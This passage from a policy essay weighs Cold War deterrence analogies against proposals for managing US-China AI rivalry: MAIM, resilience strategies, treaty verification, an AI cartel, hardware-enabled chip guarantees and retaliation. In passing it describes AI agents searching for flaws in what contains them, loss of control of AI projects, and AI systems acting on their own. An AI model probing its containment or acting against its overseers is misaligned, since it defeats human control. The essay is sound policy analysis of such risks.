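The closest nuclear precedent is probably an accident that harmed bystanders. In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll was about two and a half times as powerful as expected. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of its crew later died. Public anger over fallout helped bring about the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

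### Did Cold War theory already allow for this?

Defenders of the nuclear comparison can fairly reply that these objections apply to a simplified version of it. Schelling's model of surprise attack gave each side some chance of attacking through error or irrationality. In the 1960s the United States fitted coded locks to nuclear weapons in Europe so that neither a local commander nor a thief could use them without authorization. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to prevent more countries from getting the bomb. Strategists had already studied catalytic war, in which a third party triggers a war between two powers.

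Cold War strategists considered accidental attacks as well as the decisions of two rational governments, but their theory is less helpful to officials who need to know what to do about AI. In Schelling's main example, each side knew the other's chance of attacking by mistake. With AI, that chance may change with every new model, and two well-informed governments could easily estimate it at 1% and 20%. The theory can include accidental attacks by AI systems, but nobody can yet reliably estimate how likely they are.

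Coded locks are also an imperfect model. They protected a limited number of weapons that the armed forces could count and guard. An AI agent can search for flaws in whatever is meant to contain it, and a stolen model can run anywhere with enough chips.

Rules for reporting accidents carry over to AI better. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. A similar rule for AI would have to bind companies as well as governments, because a government cannot report an incident that a company has not disclosed to it. Even if OpenAI had told Australia as soon as it recorded the Medicare breach, the warning would have come 54 days after the breach, which would be far too late in a crisis.

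## What alternatives have been proposed, and do they escape the same problems?

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires states to leave their AI projects exposed and be ready to sabotage each other's. Most alternatives drop at least one of these requirements. Under some, states would protect AI projects so that attacking them is pointless. Under others, they would agree on limits and verify compliance, or threaten harsher retaliation against attackers.

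### Resilience

David Frelinger and Karl Mueller of RAND call their proposal AGI Rideout. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack does not have to fire on warning, because enough of it will survive to retaliate later. Frelinger and Mueller want the American AI industry to be similarly hard to disable, and they want the United States to develop ways to counter the AI-enabled weapons a rival might build on the way to AGI. Rideout aims to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes and to keep American leaders' long-term options open, rather than to win the race to AGI or slow it down.

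This approach has the advantage of relying on fewer predictions. The case for racing depends on the first state to reach AGI gaining an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and MAIM depends on states recognising a bid for superintelligence in time to stop it. A state that can absorb an attack and respond to new weapons as they appear has less need to predict either correctly. It still has to know what weapons its rival is building, but a new drone or missile is usually easier to spot than a new way to train a model.

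Mazarr's version, Resilient Equilibrium, has four elements. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and cooperate against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make a biological weapon. The United States would also learn as much as it could about Chinese progress and keep investing in AI to avoid falling far behind.

The fourth element, which Mazarr considers the most important, is resilience throughout society. It includes much stronger cybersecurity, plans for running essential services when systems fail, and work on keeping AI under control. He suspects the main danger is a growing number of serious but separate incidents, some caused by malicious people and some by AI systems acting on their own. Bombing a rival's data centres would do nothing about most of these incidents.

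The promise not to attack is probably the weakest element. Mazarr accepts that there is too little trust for promises to be enough, and Katzke and Futerman argue that no realistic commitment can change a state's incentives when its survival is at stake. A promise might still discourage small attacks, because officials could no longer present sabotage as something both sides had agreed to tolerate.

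Rideout and Resilient Equilibrium both borrow the Cold War idea of forces that can survive an attack. But a surviving data centre can't destroy the attacker, as a surviving missile submarine can. Protecting its own AI projects doesn't help a state stop a rival that is about to gain a decisive advantage. The state would have to be close enough behind to catch up, or still have a working nuclear deterrent. Mazarr's strategy therefore depends heavily on his forecast of a gradual transition, because if one country suddenly pulled far ahead, the AI projects the other had protected might have little value.

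Protection also does little about a loss of control in another country. It could make the problem worse, because if a project's developers could not shut it down, its defenses would make it harder for outsiders to do so.

### Does protection look like preparation to race?

A state planning a bid for superintelligence would want to protect its project, but so would a state that only feared sabotage. New defences therefore give a rival some reason to become more suspicious.

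Under the earlier rule for preventive attacks, this extra suspicion can make weak but conspicuous protection worse than none. Suppose a rival would lose 100 if it were defeated and expects to lose 20 through retaliation if it attacks. It thinks there is a 30% chance that the project will lead to its defeat, and a 50% chance that sabotage would prevent this. Attacking would save it 15 on average, which is less than 20, so it holds back. Suppose conspicuous new defences then raise its estimate of the chance of defeat to 60%. If they cut the chance of successful sabotage only to 40%, attacking would save it 24, and it attacks. If they cut that chance to 20%, attacking would save it only 12, and it holds back.

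Mueller is less worried about this because, as he points out in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, most ways of protecting AI add little to a country's ability to attack anyone. In Jervis's terms, they are closer to purely defensive measures, such as bars on windows, than to a navy, which can also attack.

The Cold War gives some reason for doubt, however. Bomb shelters are also defensive, but in the 1970s Paul Nitze and other American hawks saw Soviet civil defence as a sign that Moscow thought it could survive a nuclear war. They worried that the shelters might weaken the American threat to retaliate. Similarly, a country that could withstand any cyberattack might feel freer to launch its own.

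Some American arguments for resilience could also make it look like part of a race. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026), another RAND author, describes five AI races and argues that resilience could help a country succeed in all of them. He suggests that even modest advantages in resilience could grow into "decisive competitive edges" over time. He may well be right, but a Chinese analyst who read his paper alongside Frelinger and Mueller's could reasonably conclude that Americans see resilience as a way to win.

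How much a country's defensive measures alarm a rival depends largely on what they protect. Backup power for hospitals and better security for the electricity grid are useful against criminals and storms as well as foreign governments, so a rival can infer little from them about the country's plans for AI. Moving its largest AI training site into a mountain is much harder to explain. A government could start with the less alarming measures, warn its rival before hardening any major AI site, and encourage the rival to protect its own. This would follow the spirit of Schelling's advice to buy a padlock for a business partner who cannot afford one.

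Private companies own most of what the United States would need to protect. Mueller expects them to resist measures that make them less efficient unless they are convinced the measures are needed. A company that paid for duplicate sites and stricter security would have less to spend on competing with companies that did not, so resilience probably requires rules or subsidies that apply to all companies.

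### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

In the same chapter, Mueller sorts the ways to discourage a preventive attack into three approaches. They largely follow Snyder's distinction between denial and punishment, with rewards added.

He calls the first "protect and preempt". A state has to pay for most protection in advance, and it has much to protect, including chip factories, power lines, the models themselves and the people who build them. An attacker can choose the weakest of these. "Preempt" means destroying a rival's means of attack before the rival can use them, which brings back many of the dangers of MAIM.

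"Threaten and respond" may be cheaper for the United States, which already pays for armed forces meant to deter China. Its main difficulty is making the threat credible.

"Reassure and reward" is meant to make peace more attractive. American and Chinese companies might develop some AI together, or the United States might be more open about its aims. It could also deliberately leave its AI projects vulnerable, as in the MAIM proposal. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that rivals pay more attention to actions than to words. He also thinks rewards work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour, since a technology already handed over, for example, gives the recipient no further reason to cooperate. For now he sees more promise in reassuring other countries than in reassuring China, though he cautions against assuming that current hostility will last.

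Any real strategy would combine these approaches, but some combinations are self-defeating. A state cannot protect a data centre well and also leave it exposed to reassure rivals. Sharing technology may make a rival less hostile but also better able to attack.

Covert attacks are particularly hard to deter with threats. No country could bomb American data centres anonymously, because few have the necessary weapons and American sensors would detect the attack. It would be much easier to hide who had corrupted a training run or bribed an engineer.

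In an earlier example, a victim threatened its attacker with a loss of 20 but had only a 25% chance of identifying it, so the attacker's expected loss was 5. If the victim threatened a loss of 80 to compensate, the expected loss would still be 5 if the attacker saw only a 25% chance that the victim would carry out such a drastic threat. Raising the chance of identification to 75% would increase the expected loss from the original threat to 15 without making the threat harder to believe.

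Mueller calls better attribution "unequivocally desirable". It mostly is, but it carries a risk because intelligence agencies often identify hackers by breaking into the hackers' own networks. According to press reports, the United States could blame North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures partly because American spies were already inside North Korean systems. If Chinese officials found American spies in their networks, they might not be able to tell whether the spies were collecting evidence or preparing sabotage.

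Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage. That makes them less worrying but limits what deniable sabotage could achieve under MAIM.

### Could inspectors recognise a superintelligence project?

An agreement could limit the rival's project, which protection cannot do. Katzke and Futerman think states could verify a ban on superintelligence projects. But the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think AI is about as hard to control by treaty as a technology can be.

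Both sides accept the theory from Vaynman and Volpe's earlier work that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily inspectors can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely the technology is used. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look closely, and if the technology is also widespread, a close look reveals secrets unrelated to the treaty. Nuclear technology is fairly easy to inspect because most of it is in a few specialised facilities, so an inspector in a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft.

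Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone", where a technology is widely used and its uses are hard to tell apart. To check how a country was using a general-purpose model, inspectors would probably need to see the model's algorithms, training data and deployment. This could expose commercial secrets and military weaknesses, so a government might prefer an expensive arms race to such an inspection.

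Katzke and Futerman accept this about AI in general, so they would limit only superintelligence projects. With the methods of 2024, when they wrote, such a project would need the largest data centres, which satellites can find. Superintelligence also has no role in a country's economy or armed forces until someone builds it. Inspectors could therefore examine a project without learning much about either, particularly if the government kept the computers for training superintelligence separate from military ones. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and checks built into chips could fill some of the gaps.

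They also argue that the stakes are high enough for governments to accept some leaks. Suppose inspections would reveal secrets worth 3 to each side. An agreement would then be worth having if it saved each side from a loss of 9, but not from a loss of 2.

The disagreement is mainly about whether a superintelligence project would be separate from ordinary AI development. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could train a model across many scattered sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power they needed.

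There is now some evidence against them on this. The acceleration METR found in 2026 happened inside a company that sells AI to the public, as part of its work on improving its models. If superintelligence grows out of commercial products, businesses and armed forces will already depend on its earlier stages. Inspectors would then have to separate the last stage of a company's research from everything else it does, which looks much like the dead zone. A limit on the size of training sites would still be easier to check than a limit on research methods, but it would also restrict commercial AI.

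Katzke and Futerman expect a treaty to need little enforcement. They think restraint is in both countries' interests, and that the prospect of war over a violation may be enough to deter one. This brings back a version of MAIM's threat. If American intelligence found signs of a secret Chinese project, the president would still have to decide, on imperfect evidence, whether to attack. However, the evidence should be better than without a treaty, and a complying state would have a recognised way to prove its compliance.

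### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe do not think states can control AI itself, so they would try to make its military uses easier to recognise. Governments have sometimes done this with other technologies without meaning to. In the early 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put many of their missiles in hardened underground silos to help them survive an attack, while space rockets stayed above ground and used liquid fuel because their designers cared most about how much they could lift. These changes made the two much easier to tell apart.

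AI could have the opposite effect if governments do nothing. For instance, warships need living quarters for their crews, but a crewless warship might look just like a crewless cargo ship.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which the leading states and companies would agree on common standards and impose stricter rules on outsiders. Members might put digital watermarks in military AI systems, run those systems on special chips, and develop them on networks cut off from civilian ones. They could audit each other's systems and require other countries to follow the same rules in return for military AI or security guarantees. One model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which countries that export nuclear technology agree on whom they will sell to and what terms they will set.

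Companies might join for commercial reasons. In other industries, some have accepted restrictions because certified products, such as timber, sell for more. Others have accepted them for fear of exclusion, as when American chemical companies stood to lose up to $600 million a year if the United States stayed out of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments can also provide help that companies cannot easily replace, such as the customs checks that keep diamonds from war zones out of the legal trade. Fear of exclusion seems the most relevant of these reasons to AI companies, since governments are major customers for AI.

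Watermarks would identify military systems, but a government trying to hide a weapon could leave them out, so a missing watermark would not prove that a system was civilian. Auditors would have to search civilian systems for hidden military ones, which would expose the secrets the cartel was supposed to protect. Vaynman and Volpe hope that adopting the rules early would at least make later cheating harder. They note that Iran found its nuclear work harder to hide because it had already accepted international safeguards.

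They also set out three conditions for their proposal to work: no member can keep a secret lead for long, cheating brings only a limited advantage, and the first state to reach AGI cannot eliminate its rivals. They expect these conditions to hold because Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones and because companies tend to publicise their breakthroughs. The second reason looks weaker now that AI companies keep some of their best models private for months.

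A cartel could reduce suspicion about drones, missiles and other AI-enabled weapons. It is much less useful if one side could gain a decisive advantage, the case that most worries MAIM's supporters, because such an advantage would violate the conditions a cartel depends on.

### Guarantees built into chips

An ideal inspection would reveal only whether a state was complying with an agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a way for AI chips to come closer to this. Each chip would be sealed in a tamper-resistant case with a second processor that could prove what the chip had done or would be able to do. The processor might confirm, for example, that the chip had not helped train a model above an agreed size, without revealing anything else about the chip's work. Governments could also have the processor block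 forbidden uses automatically.

Neither the United States nor China would rely on security chips that the other might have secretly weakened. Engineers from both countries could design the chips together and explain every choice. Alternatively, each device could have two security processors, one from each side, and shut down if they give different results. Or each side could build the protective cases for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open.

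Inspectors would then have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking perhaps one finished device in a thousand for detailed examination. If a cheat slipped 1,000 compromised devices through the factory, the chance that at least one would end up in the sample is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%.

Random sampling would almost certainly detect a scheme involving 10,000 compromised devices, but the chance would fall to about 10% with only 100. It is therefore good at catching someone who wants to equip a secret data centre, but poor at catching someone who needs only a few chips. A thief trying to get a powerful model out of a protected system might need just one. The proposal therefore also includes a register of chips, surprise inspections of data centres, and continued spying.

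The biggest practical obstacle is the stock of AI chips without these guarantees. Governments would have to count them and perhaps recall some to add the guarantees. Aarne and Petrie think governments could account for most of these chips, but doubt that anyone could conclusively prove that no government had a secret data centre. A country that made its own chips could also stop adding the guarantees. Other countries would probably notice, but would then have to decide how to respond.

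This is a promising but slow way out of the dead zone. Aarne and Petrie think governments could expand a basic system fairly quickly but would need considerably more time to build a very reliable one. If governments wait until superintelligence seems close, they will probably be too late to build the reliable version.

### Stronger retaliation

A state could also try to deter sabotage by threatening something other than the attacker's AI projects. Mueller explains that a country losing the race may be happy to see both sides' projects destroyed, because it would lose less than the leader. The leader would then need to threaten something the other side valued more, perhaps its trade or its military bases. Mazarr's strategy also relies on having several ways to retaliate.

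This is deterrence by punishment, and it has the credibility problem that Kaufmann saw in massive retaliation. American nuclear weapons probably discourage attacks large enough to cripple the country's AI industry, but they are much less likely to discourage someone from corrupting a training run. The threshold for a nuclear response lies somewhere in between, and neither side can be sure where.

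Mueller lists some ways to make smaller threats more believable. A leader can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to abandon, or draw an explicit red line, though the rival then learns how far it can safely go. A state could also put data centres near cities, so that an attack on them would be more likely to escalate. But Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building them away from cities, so that a rival can credibly threaten a limited strike. Building near cities might deter more attacks, but any that happened would kill many more people.

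Some threats are credible on their own because the victim would gain by carrying them out. For instance, after a serious attack, a country might stop selling advanced chips to the attacker simply to protect itself.

The most serious weakness of stronger retaliation is that it also protects a state making a bid for superintelligence. Rivals will find it hard to tell whether a threat to retaliate is meant to defend ordinary AI projects or to buy time for such a bid. The threat would alarm them less if the state making it also accepted limits on its own research.

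### Where the camps agree

The table compares what the main proposals require.

| | What states need to see | Speed of AI progress it can handle | Trust it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | A rival's new weapons | Slow enough to build defences and keep up | Little, except for promises not to attack |
| Treaty on superintelligence projects | Very large training sites | Slow enough to negotiate first | Some, supported by inspections |
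| AI cartel | Which systems are military | No sudden, lasting lead | Enough for members to accept audits |
| Guarantees in chips | Where chips are and who makes them | Slow enough to replace or register existing chips | Little in the rival, but a lot in the hardware |
| Stronger retaliation | Who carried out an attack | Fast, unless AI defeats the means of retaliation | Almost none, but rivals must believe the threat |

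MAIM works poorly if states cannot see each other's progress. The alternatives mostly reduce that problem or replace it with an easier one, but many of them need more time. After the first atomic bombs, it took 23 years for both superpowers to have a secure second-strike capability. According to an essay listed on RAND's *Research and Commentary* page, nuclear strategists had time to adapt, but people dealing with AGI will not.

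Officials' beliefs about how much time they have could matter as much as how much they actually have. Officials who think a rival is months away from superintelligence are unlikely to start designing a new kind of chip, even if that would be the best policy for a ten-year transition. Practice might help them consider the slower options before they feel rushed. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants work through an imagined security crisis that is also a step towards a world transformed by AI.

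Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, look for aims that people can share despite these disagreements. They argue that humanity will benefit from AI only if people living alongside it keep a meaningful say over their future. Arranging this will take time, so countries also need a security system stable enough to let them do it. Yuan (2026), summarising the paper for a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, highlights its claim that Washington and Beijing both want to keep their power of self-determination.

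People could agree with this and still disagree about what to do. An American who thinks Chinese superintelligence would end self-determination might see it as a reason to race, while someone more worried about losing control of AI might want to stop. But the shared aim is still a reason to support measures that keep several policies possible, such as protecting power grids, improving attribution and developing ways to verify an agreement. Yuan's centre also translated the paper for Chinese readers, which is modest evidence that some Chinese researchers think the argument is worth discussing.
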